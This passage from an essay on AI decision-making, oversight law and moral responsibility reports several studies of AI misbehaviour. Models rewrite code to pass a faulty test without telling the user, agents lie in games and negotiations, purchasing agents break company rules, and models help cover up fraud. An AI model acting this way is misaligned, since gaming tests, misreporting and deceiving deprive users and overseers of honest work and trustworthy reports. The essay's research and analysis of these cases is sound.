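Bail decisions are a real example of the problem this reply raises. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) compared an algorithm with New York City judges deciding whether to jail defendants until trial. In a simulation, the algorithm could have jailed up to 42 percent fewer people with no rise in missed court dates, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. The figure is an estimate, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But suppose it is roughly right, and a defendant whom the algorithm would have released lost his job while in jail. It would be little comfort to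 him that a judge had taken moral responsibility for the decision, especially after a three-minute hearing.

Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, for instance when the alternative is a long delay, and she would not stop people who have faced biased judges from choosing an AI judge. On her view, then, people can waive their right to a human decision, but this helps the defendant only if he knows which judge would treat him better.

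A different compromise is to require a human decision only when the outcome is bad for the person concerned. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a disability benefit and half are entitled to it. Officials are right about 80 percent of applicants and a system about 90 percent, each is equally accurate for both groups, and their errors are independent. The agency could let the system approve applications by itself, but have an official decide afresh whenever it proposes a refusal:

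| Who decides | Entitled people refused | Others paid by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The system alone | 500 | 500 |
| The system approves, officials decide the rest | 100 | 1,400 |

The mixed arrangement makes more mistakes than the system alone (1,500 against 1,000), but most of them cost the public money and far fewer leave a disabled person without an income. Nobody loses a benefit without a human decision. The conflict between accuracy and respect is therefore smaller for benefits than it first appears. It is harder to avoid in criminal courts, where wrongly releasing someone dangerous can lead to another person's death. The arrangement also works only if officials decide afresh, because if they approve every refusal the system proposes, the results are the same as the system's alone.

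### What European law protects

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't cover decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the organization must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A parliament could therefore authorize fully automated benefit decisions, and this rule is closer to Estlund's position than to Susienka's.

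The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee give the final approval. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank had refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it disclosed only the general method and argued that the decision was the bank's. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, nobody would owe the woman an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

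Under the judgment, the label on each step matters less than how much the outcome depends on the score. The judgment sets no threshold for that dependence. If a benefits office follows its system in 95 percent of cases, it might depend on the system enough to fall under the rule, or its staff might agree with the system that often because it is good.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or ignore the output, and stop the system. High-risk systems include those that help judges apply the law and those that public authorities use to decide on benefits. For courts, the Act's preamble adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

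None of these oversight duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the uses in courts and benefits offices, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Governments have endorsed human control in more general terms. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. China's account of the November summit between Presidents Trump and Xi used similar language.

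### Approving every answer

Rules like Article 14 assume that a person who can overrule a system will do so at the right moments. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that the evidence does not support this assumption. Worse, in Green's view, having a human overseer makes governments more comfortable using faulty algorithms and lets them blame front-line staff for the results. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works, and would have the public review this evidence before the agency could adopt the system.

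From 2014, Poland's job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, and a person's group determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but Jędrzej Niklas reported for AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases.

That figure is some evidence that the staff had stopped deciding, but not proof. If a system is right in 99 cases out of 100, a careful official who catches every mistake will approve 99 of its answers, and one who never opens the files will approve all 100, so they differ only on the wrong answer. An agency could test for this by adding a few files with errors that officials ought to notice. It should also ask whether officials have time to read the files, and whether their managers treat every disagreement as a delay.

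An official who would approve anything the system recommends is not deciding individual cases. The people who adopted the system and set its thresholds have in effect decided them in advance, without meeting any of the applicants. This may be acceptable for many routine benefits, just as a parliament may set a pension age, but it does not give anyone the individual attention that Susienka thinks a prisoner deserves. Susienka doubts that a human signature is enough, because pressure to be efficient would discourage people from overriding the system.

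### A minister and an arbitrator

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet and said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders to rid them of corruption. Presidential decrees made Rama responsible for Diella, and 39 opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul those parts of the decrees.

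The court rejected the request in October 2026. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports the court's view that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is accountable for them. The court also decided that it had no power to review the decrees, so it did not rule that a machine may be a minister. Its full reasoning suggests that a machine may not. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as an instrument for processing procurement data, with no legal capacity of its own, so the rules on who may become a minister did not apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

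The transfer of power has not happened in practice either. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the Albanian government promises that technology will support every step of procurement while people still make the decisions. In the same document, Rama says the government is only now ready to start building the system, in which Diella is to oversee how officials write specifications and evaluate bids.

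Replacing a minister with an AI system would not have removed people from the process, because somebody has to build the system and choose its criteria. In September 2026, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over alleged bid-rigging.

Handing decisions to AI is easier in arbitration, since both sides can agree to it. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes in which the parties submit only documents. It drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and issues. The parties' consent provides the right to decide, which Estlund argues expertise alone does not.

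People who hire a human arbitrator have not consented to a machine's judgment, even if it would be better. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too heavily on AI. It also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious signs, such as invented citations. A sensible, well-written award might come from an arbitrator who studied the dispute for a month or from one who signed an AI draft with little review. Saluja and Chatterjee's *AI in arbitration and its effect on juniors in law firms* reports that practitioners at a Singapore International Arbitration Centre symposium wanted tribunals to be more open about how they use AI, and held that AI should not make the final decision.

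## What a system can do and what its user intended

People who are entitled to make a decision may still use AI to carry it out dishonestly. For example, a writing tool can turn a few notes into a polished hotel review. One user stayed at the hotel, liked the breakfast and wants help describing it, while another owns the hotel and wants praise from an invented guest. The tool may write almost the same review for both, but only the owner is trying to deceive anyone.

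The tool has the same capacity to write a convincing review in both cases, but the users' purposes differ. A system also has tendencies, which are things it often does without being asked. If the guest types only "nice hotel, good breakfast" and the tool invents a rooftop pool, the review is false even though the guest never meant to mislead anyone. US regulators complained about invented details of this kind in a case against the writing service Rytr.

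Researchers can compare tendencies by giving several systems the same task. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes programming tasks that no honest solution could complete because one test was faulty. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its solution to satisfy the faulty test in 103 of 120 attempts, and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 19 of those. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never rewrote theirs to satisfy the test in 240 attempts, and reported the fault in 238. Yet when the researchers asked all three models what they would do in 200 written dilemmas, none ever chose the shortcut, so asking a model about its behaviour is a poor way to discover its tendencies.

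Researchers can also keep the system the same and change the instruction. In a game described in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), AI agents announced what they would do next, such as whom they would attack. Without permission to lie, 44 percent of their announcements turned out false, and with permission 65 percent did. The 44 percent measures the agents' own tendency to lie, and the permission added 21 points. The 44 percent may be too high, since an agent that changed its plan would also count as lying.

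### Whether tools are neutral

Many engineers think that technology is neutral and that only people's uses of it are good or bad. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended this view in a 2014 paper called "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), sets out Pitt's argument roughly like this:

1. An artefact contains values in a meaningful sense only if people can find those values by examining it.
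2. Nobody can find values by examining an artefact.
3. So artefacts contain no values, except perhaps in a trivial sense.

Pitt imagines someone looking at the blueprint of a bridge that a planner supposedly made too low for buses, to keep poor and Black passengers away from a beach. The blueprint gives the bridge's height among many other numbers, but none of them is labelled as a value. Pitt grants that engineers weigh cost against safety in their designs, but he thinks all human decisions involve values in that way, so this doesn't distinguish technology. He also insists that "machines don't make you do anything" and worries that people will blame their own choices on machines.

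Miller replies that we can often find a value by asking why a feature is there. Some city benches have high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a value-laden function well, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. The value then lasts as long as the object does, so the bars still stop people from lying down long after the council that ordered them has left office. Miller also points out that weapons companies use the neutrality argument to escape blame.

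The bench shows how hard the principle can be to apply, since bars also help older people stand up. In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) agrees with Miller that technology can embody values but thinks Miller argues for this badly. Heyndels also thinks Pitt is wrong to treat artefacts as mere physical objects, because people make artefacts for a purpose. Historians can investigate what an artefact's designers intended, and social scientists can study how people use it and what unintended effects it has. If most people use it for something quite different from what its designers intended, it may come to embody a different value.

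For Pitt, a general-purpose language model would be like paper, on which people can write honest reviews or fake ones. Miller's principle leads to much the same conclusion about the model's ability to write, because that ability has many honest uses. But the principle would condemn a button marked "write 50 reviews by different guests", which is hard to justify except as a way to fake reviews. On Heyndels's account, the answer depends partly on how people use the product. A review tool could embody deceit if most of its customers used it to fake reviews, even if its designers had only honest travellers in mind.

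Whether tools are neutral matters less for responsibility than it seems to. Even if only people have values, developers are people, and they decide what to train a model to refuse. It is wrong to sell lock picks to someone who has just said he plans to burgle a house, whether or not lock picks are neutral. A tool can also increase wrongdoing by making it easier, without forcing anyone to do it. Writing 50 fake reviews by hand might take days, and some hotel owners who wouldn't spend that long will do it if it takes five minutes.

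In an essay for the think tank IEET, John Danaher suggests that neutrality is a tempting view because, for most of history, humans conceived, made and used every technology, so there was always somebody to praise or blame. He thinks the view would fail if a technology developed preferences of its own and acted on them. A tool that adds rooftop pools is a much milder case, but the user's purpose doesn't explain that falsehood either.

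### What raises the maker's responsibility

If the hotel owner publishes a fake review, the owner is responsible for it. The company that made the tool may be responsible too, but that doesn't reduce the owner's responsibility, just as two people who rob a shop together can each be fully to blame. Four things make the company's responsibility greater.

A developer's responsibility for a misuse depends partly on how easily it could have foreseen it. Nobody expects a company to predict every misuse of a general-purpose model, but anyone who sells a tool for writing reviews can predict that some people will use it to write fake ones. Not having thought about it is a weak excuse. Heyndels argues that designers can be blameworthy for their ignorance, because people who make new products that many will use have a heavy duty to assess possible harm.

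Another consideration is how easily the company could have prevented the fake reviews. Suppose people ask the tool for 100,000 reviews a month, of which 2,000 are fake. A filter that blocks 90 percent of the fakes and 1 percent of the honest reviews would stop 1,800 fakes but also 980 honest reviews, so the company might reasonably hesitate to use it. It could instead have the tool ask users what happened during their stay and include only the details they give. This would take honest users a minute and stop the tool from inventing details such as rooftop pools, though a determined liar could still make up a stay.

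The company's responsibility also grows if it profits from the misuse. If a tenth of its income comes from customers who each order hundreds of reviews of the same business, it has an obvious reason not to look into what they are doing. That income makes it fairer to expect the company to pay for prevention, though it doesn't prove bad intent.

Finally, a company's responsibility depends on how much control it keeps after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can notice repeated misuse and change the model for everyone. A company that has published the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) cannot take them back. It is less to blame for failing to stop later misuse, but it had more reason to test the model carefully before publishing.

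### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied what people ask machines to do when cheating pays, using 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the first two, people saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for a reported one, two cents for a two, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

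Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, and the researchers varied how they instructed it. The results were very similar in the first experiment, in which 597 people had no choice about delegating, and in the second, in which 801 people could report the rolls themselves if they preferred:

| How people reported the rolls | What they had to do to cheat fully | Honest |
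|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Report a six every time | 95% |
| By writing rules | Tell the program to report a six for every roll | About 75% |
| By choosing examples | Train it on data in which every report was a six | About 50% |
| By setting a goal | Turn a dial to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The vague goal clearly encouraged cheating, but the fall in honesty from 95 to 15 percent probably exaggerates how much. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only "maximize accuracy" as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest 14 percent of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. The participants were not choosing at random, because that would have put only a sixth of the dishonest ones on the setting for full cheating. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*,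 between a third and a half of them cheated fully. A dial that offers "maximize profit" may also have suggested to some people that the researchers found this acceptable.

The drop to 75 percent among people who wrote rules surprised the researchers. These participants had to spell out each false report, so they could hardly deny what they were asking for, yet they were five times as likely to cheat as people who reported for themselves. Delegating the report seems to have been enough to make cheating easier.

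### Why a vague goal helps people cheat

Someone who types "six" after rolling a one knows that they are lying. If they instead turn a dial to "maximize profit", they name a result and leave the method to the machine. When the machine misreports the roll, they collect the money without having asked for a lie. They can tell others, and perhaps themselves, that they only wanted to do well. The economist Agne Kajackaite, who was not involved in the research, similarly explained in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* that lying damages people's self-image, and that nudging someone else towards a lie may damage it less.

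This excuse was weak in the die-roll task. The rolls were fixed, so the machine could raise the profit only by misreporting them, as anyone who thought about it would have realized. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Rahwan says that participants seemed aware of their moral responsibility, but that delegating made it easier to ignore.

People apparently took the opportunity to cheat through vague instructions when they had it, but there is less evidence that they sought it out. In the second experiment, about half delegated whichever method they had, although the researchers had expected more to delegate when they could use examples or a goal.

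Outside the laboratory, a vague goal can usually be met honestly too, which gives the person who set it a better excuse. Suppose the doctor's hospital tells the AI agent that handles its bills to increase revenue. The agent might find treatments the hospital forgot to charge for, or it might record short consultations as long ones. The manager who set the goal may have wanted only the first, may have hoped for the second, or may have preferred not to think about it. The Max Planck Institute gives a real example in which a ride-hailing app's pricing algorithm encouraged drivers to move elsewhere, creating an artificial shortage that raised fares.

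*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports that AI purchasing agents treated a company's rule about using certified suppliers as something to weigh against saving money, and openly justified their violations. A manager who reads such a justification and lets the agent continue can no longer claim ignorance of the violation.

Developers set vague goals too. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training bargaining agents to maximize their own gains made them more deceptive, even though the training did not specifically reward deception. A company that trains a sales agent this way may end up with one that lies, even if neither the company nor its customers asked for that. Now that researchers have published this effect, such a company can foresee it.

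The agents may then attribute their behaviour to the user. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), an agent admitted withholding information about an item's value but wrote that it was "strictly following the system instructions to win the negotiation". Such statements are weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, since a model can produce a plausible excuse whatever the cause was. If the user and the agent can each blame the other, neither account settles who is responsible.

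### Who carries out a dishonest request

Köbis and colleagues also compared people with language models as assistants. They had 390 people write instructions, in ordinary language, for a person and for an AI system that would report die rolls for them. The writers said they had asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than people. Another 975 people then carried out the instructions, earning five cents for each report that matched what the writer wanted, so refusing a request to cheat cost them money.

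When a request was fully dishonest, 42 percent of people complied, while GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time. The pattern was the same in a task about tax. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had an assistant report their income, 35 percent of which would go to the Red Cross as a tax. People complied with 26 percent of fully dishonest requests and GPT-4 with 61 percent. The participants who wrote the requests intended to declare slightly less of their income through a machine (83 percent) than through a person (85 percent).

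The machines increased cheating more by complying with requests to cheat than by leading people to ask for more cheating. If ten people ask an assistant to cheat fully on the die rolls, a human will comply with about four of them and GPT-4 with about nine.

The researchers then tried to stop the models from complying by adding a general reminder about honesty, a statement that misreporting is dishonest, or a ban on misreporting. They placed it either in the developer's instructions or at the end of the user's message. The ban at the end of the user's message worked best. Köbis and colleagues find this discouraging, because nobody can write a ban for every kind of cheating. That problem applies to a general-purpose model, but the company that sells the review tool knows which kind of cheating to expect. It could automatically add "do not invent experiences" to every request, so it has less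 excuse than the company that made the underlying model.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with 2026 models. The nearest recent studies suggest that obedience now depends heavily on the model and on how plainly wrong the request is. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) tested nine models on audit work, where professional rules are explicit. None yielded significantly when a client asked for a lower estimate, and eight of the nine escalated the matter when the client hinted at a job offer. They changed an estimate more readily when a partner or colleague wanted it to be more cautious.

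*I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports much worse behaviour. The researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits, then gave them instructions that meant helping to cover up fraud and violent crime. Twelve followed these instructions at least half the time. The four that resisted included GPT-5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet had carried out 98 percent of the fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task. So a model can refuse to hide a violent crime and still help someone cheat for a few cents. Neither study put people in the same position, so neither can show whether machines are still more obedient than humans.

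*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to build AI agents that refuse to break the law even when the people they work for order them to. If the proposal worked, a vague goal would be much less useful to a tax cheat, because the agent would pursue it only by legal means. It would not prevent lies about the die rolls, since lying about them in an experiment is probably not a crime.

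### Reading intention from an instruction

Some instructions leave no doubt about what the user intended. One participant in the tax task wrote, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." A participant in the die-roll task told the AI to do what it thought was right, but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

Köbis and colleagues obtained three judgments of what the die-roll instructions asked for. The people who wrote the instructions classed 25 percent of them as requests to cheat, GPT-4 classed 26 percent that way, and independent human raters 40 percent. Nearly all of the difference between the writers and the raters concerned partial cheating, which the writers saw in 10 percent of instructions and the raters in 25 percent. Both groups classed 15 percent as requests for full cheating. People apparently recognize blunt requests but disagree about hints. The raters may have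 been too suspicious, or the writers may have been unwilling to admit what they wanted, and the text alone can't show which.

A vague instruction is even weaker evidence when most users are honest. Suppose again that 2 percent of requests to the review tool are for fake reviews, and that people requesting fakes are three times as likely as real guests to give no details of their stay. Only about 6 percent of the requests without details would be for fakes, so a company that banned everyone who sent such a request would mostly be banning real guests.

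Other records would reveal more about the user's intent. A booking shows whether the reviewer ever stayed at the hotel, which no wording of the request can show. A history of requests shows whether one account asked for 40 reviews in 40 different voices. If the user set a goal on a dial, investigators would need to know which other settings were available and which was the default, since leaving a default alone is weaker evidence of intent than changing it. The choice of system can also be evidence, because someone who chooses an assistant for its record of cheating may never need to give it a dishonest instruction. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who picked an assistant after seeing its past die-roll reports preferred dishonest ones.

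Similar evidence about the maker includes its test results, advertising, the complaints it received and what it changed afterwards. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, who can act on a hint. Keeping all of this evidence would intrude on honest users' privacy, so a company might keep detailed logs only where the likely harm is serious.

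The most useful evidence of intent is often what someone did after seeing the results. The hospital manager may not have expected the billing agent to bill short consultations as long ones. But if the manager notices this in the first month's bills and leaves the goal unchanged, the second month's false bills are intentional, even though the instruction is still only about revenue.

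## Who is responsible when nobody intended the harm

Suppose the liver system marks a spot as harmless, the doctor looks at the scan and agrees, and the patient dies of liver cancer two years later. The developer tested the system properly, the hospital used it as instructed, and the doctor took reasonable care. Nobody intended the death, and nobody ignored a known problem, as the hospital manager would by leaving the billing agent's goal unchanged after seeing the false bills. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is responsible for such a death, and about how much it matters if nobody is.

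### Machines that learn

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee how it will behave.
2. A machine that learns acquires behaviour that neither its makers nor its users specified.
3. So its makers and users cannot fully control or predict it.
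4. So they are not responsible for harm that results from what it has learned.
5. The machine is not responsible either, because it is not a fit target for blame.
6. So nobody is responsible.

Responsibility for unintended harm is harder to assign when a neural network fails than when ordinary software does. An AI engineer told Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues for *No One to Blame* (2026) that a failure in a traditional program can be traced to, say, line 300 of a particular file. A neural network that overlooks a tumour has no equivalent line, because nobody wrote the part that failed.

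Step 1 is unclear about how much a person has to foresee. If they must foresee the particular harm, hardly anyone is responsible for any accident, since even a driver who reads messages at the wheel cannot foresee whom they will hit. If they need only foresee the kind of harm, a developer of diagnostic software usually can, because every such system misses some tumours. Step 4 follows only on the first, stricter reading.

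Step 2 also fits many current systems only loosely. A model like the liver system usually stops learning when the developer releases it, so the developer can test exactly what the hospital will use. Matthias's description better fits an AI agent that keeps notes between tasks and changes its behaviour as they accumulate.

In the example, everyone knew that the system was wrong on one scan in ten, and the hospital used it because the doctor alone was wrong on two in ten. They foresaw deaths like this one and reasonably accepted the risk. Nobody is to blame, but that is because nobody did anything wrong, not because the machine was unpredictable.

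### Four different gaps

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that people use "responsibility gap" for four separate problems:

| Gap | What is missing | In the patient's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain the harm to the people it affected | The doctor can't tell the family why the system missed the tumour |
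| Public accountability | Anyone who can explain it to the public | The hospital can't tell a regulator which patients the system fails |
| Active responsibility | Anyone who treats preventing the harm as their job | Nobody retests the system after the hospital buys a new scanner |

Matthias's argument is mainly about culpability, and closing the culpability gap would not close the others. A court could convict the doctor without anyone learning why the system missed the tumour. Conversely, a hospital could appoint someone to retest the system after every equipment change. That might save many patients, but it would give this patient's family nobody to blame.

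The gap in active responsibility seems the most serious, because it leads to further deaths. It is also the easiest to close, since a hospital can assign that responsibility before anything goes wrong.

### Would it matter if nobody were to blame?

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. He argues that people hold one another responsible in several ways, some of which aim to correct what went wrong rather than to find a culprit. The hospital can be responsible in this sense for finding out why the system missed the tumour and for making a repeat less likely, even if no one there was at fault.

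Matthias could answer that this changes the subject, since he asked who deserves blame and Tigard says who should fix the system. Tigard has a stronger reply if the main purpose of blame is to correct people's behaviour. But many people think that wrongdoers deserve blame even when blaming them will change nothing, and they will find his answer incomplete.

Peter Königs asks why a responsibility gap would be a problem. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) describes him as a deflationist, someone who thinks existing institutions can deal with whatever uncertainty remains. A hypothetical example supports him. Suppose doctors working alone miss 200 of every 1,000 cancers, 50 of them through carelessness, and a system misses 100, none through anyone's fault. If the hospital switches to the system, nobody will be to blame for any missed cancer, but 100 fewer will be missed,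 and few patients would give up that improvement to have someone to blame.

The figures hold only if the system stays accurate when nobody fears blame for its mistakes. Fear of blame is one reason companies test their products, and a company that could always plead that its system was unpredictable might test less. The law can restore the incentive to test by making the company pay for harm whether or not it was at fault. If the law does this, and someone is obliged to explain such deaths and prevent more of them, I think Königs is right that having nobody to blame would do little harm.

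People may still find it hard to accept that no one is to blame. John Danaher has written of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm that a machine caused, but no one deserves punishment. One danger is that they will punish an innocent person.

### Answering without being at fault

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child who has dashed into the road. Williams used the case to show that a blameless person can still have a special relation to a harm. Nobody should blame the driver, but we would think badly of him if he felt no more about it than a passer-by.

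Maximilian Kiener makes a related claim about what such people owe. He calls it strict moral answerability, borrowing "strict" from the law, where strict liability does not depend on fault. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply the idea to a professor whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent declines low-priority meetings, and over several weeks it cuts a student off from supervision. The professor could not have read every message without making the agent pointless, and no single refusal looked alarming. Their argument that she must answer to the student has three steps:

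1. Her role gives her a duty to guard against certain kinds of harm, including the neglect of her students.
2. Anyone with such a duty has a chance to take precautions in advance. She could tell the agent that supervision matters and check each week which meetings it declined.
3. If harm of that kind happens anyway, she owes the people affected an answer, even if her precautions were flawless.

The professor can owe the student an answer without deserving blame. She may be able to justify what happened, or excuse it by showing that she could not reasonably have known about the problem. She may also be able to show that the agent did not cause the harm, or that her role did not require her to prevent it. If she can do none of these, she can apologize. The student is entitled to an answer even if the professor cannot reconstruct why the agent declined the meetings.

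David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what they had a chance to avoid. If the professor could not have foreseen the harm, she has nothing to answer for. Kiener replies that she had her chance earlier, when she decided which precautions to take. This works if she could at least have imagined that kind of harm, but otherwise she had no earlier chance either. Baum and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by limiting her answerability to harms that her role required her to guard against.

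Their account fits the patient's death well. The doctor and the hospital owe the family an explanation, and so does the developer if its software failed to do what they had reasonably asked for. Each owes a full explanation, even if the others owe one too. But an explanation can be easy to give, and Baum and colleagues don't settle who should pay compensation. They also set aside cases with several agents working for several people, where it may be hardest to work out whose role covered the harm.

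### Can the system carry any of the responsibility?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, calls the responsibility gap a "mirage". Sarma argues that norms can govern only something that treats certain acts as forbidden whatever the benefit and that stops when it is about to commit one. Language models trained with human feedback do not meet this condition, because their training reduces every value to a single score. If accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user is worth 101, the model will sacrifice accuracy. Sarma concludes that such a model is an instrument and can bear no responsibility, so all of it rests with the people who design, deploy and operate the system.

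The premise about training is open to doubt. Developers use the score to shape the model, but the finished model doesn't have to use any score when it answers. Natural selection also favoured a single quantity, roughly the number of surviving descendants, and it produced some people who will not break a promise whatever the consequences. Sarma replies to comparisons with people that human minds do more than optimize, but whether trained models also do more is the question in dispute.

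Even if Sarma is right about the models, it does not follow that their designers and operators are responsible. Matthias agrees that the machine bears no responsibility. A hailstorm bears no responsibility for a ruined harvest either, and this does not make the farmer responsible. Sarma needs a reason why somebody must be responsible. Kiener's account of roles could supply one, though only for the duty to answer.

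*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, a 2025 paper by Joel Leibo and colleagues, suggests instead that it could be useful to hold some AI systems themselves accountable. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies grant to solve practical problems, rather than a fact to be discovered about an entity. A society could give an AI agent a few of these, such as the ability to make contracts and a duty to pay for damage, without deciding whether it is conscious or should vote. Maritime courts do something similar when they cannot reach a ship's owner and seize the ship to satisfy a claim.

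Nguyen and colleagues object that nobody can imprison an AI system or make it feel remorse. One professional they interviewed compared harm by an AI system to a dog bite, for which the victim sues the owner. But a court can take money from an agent's fund whether or not the agent feels anything. The greater danger is that owners will use their agents to avoid liability. If the law requires an agent to hold $1 million and the agent causes $5 million of damage, its victims will be $4 million short unless they can also claim against the owner. Personhood would help most when no owner can be found, though victims would then be compensated without receiving an explanation.

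### A proof that responsibility runs out

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to have proved that, in some groups of people and AI agents, no acceptable division of responsibility exists. They require a division to meet four conditions:

- **Attributability:** only those who helped cause an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share exceeds the probability they could have given the outcome when they acted.
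- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share is more than trivial.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to one.

The theorem applies only to groups with a feedback loop between people and AI. For example, a diagnostic system informs a treatment system, which advises a doctor, whose decisions feed back into the diagnostic system. Each AI agent's autonomy score is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The lowest score in the loop is Λ.

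There are also three technical assumptions. Each AI agent's behaviour must be a mixture of doing what people want and acting on its own. Those who influence an outcome, and only they, must be able to foresee it to some extent. The loop must settle into a single stable state.

The proof then takes a few lines. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by the first condition nobody else bears responsibility for them. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that the AI agents' autonomy limits everyone's foresight to 1 − Λ. With *n* members, the shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than one whenever

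Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

In a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 30 percent of the responsibility, so at least 10 percent is left over.

None of the paper's three main examples passes the threshold. The hospital scores 0.175 against a threshold of 0.67. A group of traders with eight AI agents scores 0.62, and a government office has no loop because officials review everything the AI produces before they act. Tibebu and Shemtaga get the trading group past the threshold by raising its AI agents' autonomy. They also ran the model on 3,000 computer-generated groups, which, as they say, tests its internal consistency but not whether it fits real organizations.

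Several of the proof's assumptions do not fit them. The loop leaves out the developer who trained the diagnostic system and the director who bought it. Both influence what happens to patients, and the director can switch the system off. Counting them as contributors adds people who can bear responsibility, and the proof no longer works as written.

The foreseeability condition gives strange results even without AI. Suppose a drunk surgeon operates with a 20 percent chance of killing the patient, and the patient dies as a result. If nobody else contributed, the condition limits the surgeon's responsibility to 20 percent and assigns the other 80 percent to no one. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid such cases below their threshold by assuming that the contributors' probabilities always add up to at least one, but in most accidents they don't. Ordinarily we hold people fully responsible for taking a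 risk they had no right to take, even if the harm was unlikely.

The proof also has a gap. It shows at most that members of the loop have little information about what an autonomous agent will do, but its conclusion is that they cannot give the outcome a high probability. Someone who knows nothing special about a lottery ticket can still be almost certain that it will lose. Likewise, the manager who told the billing agent to increase revenue may have no idea which bills it will inflate and still be nearly sure that it will inflate some.

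The completeness condition causes the contradiction. Baum and colleagues reject the idea behind this condition, writing that responsibility is "not a pie", so one person's share need not shrink because someone else is responsible too. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves suggest avoiding the contradiction by assigning responsibility to groups, and they concede that the impossibility disappears if a group's joint contribution is enough. The theorem is best read as a warning to organizations that try to assign each participant a percentage of the responsibility.

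### Blaming the nearest person

When people want someone to blame and can't blame the machine, they often blame whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone. The person absorbs blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system signaled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators thought it was shut, and they took much of the blame for what they did next.

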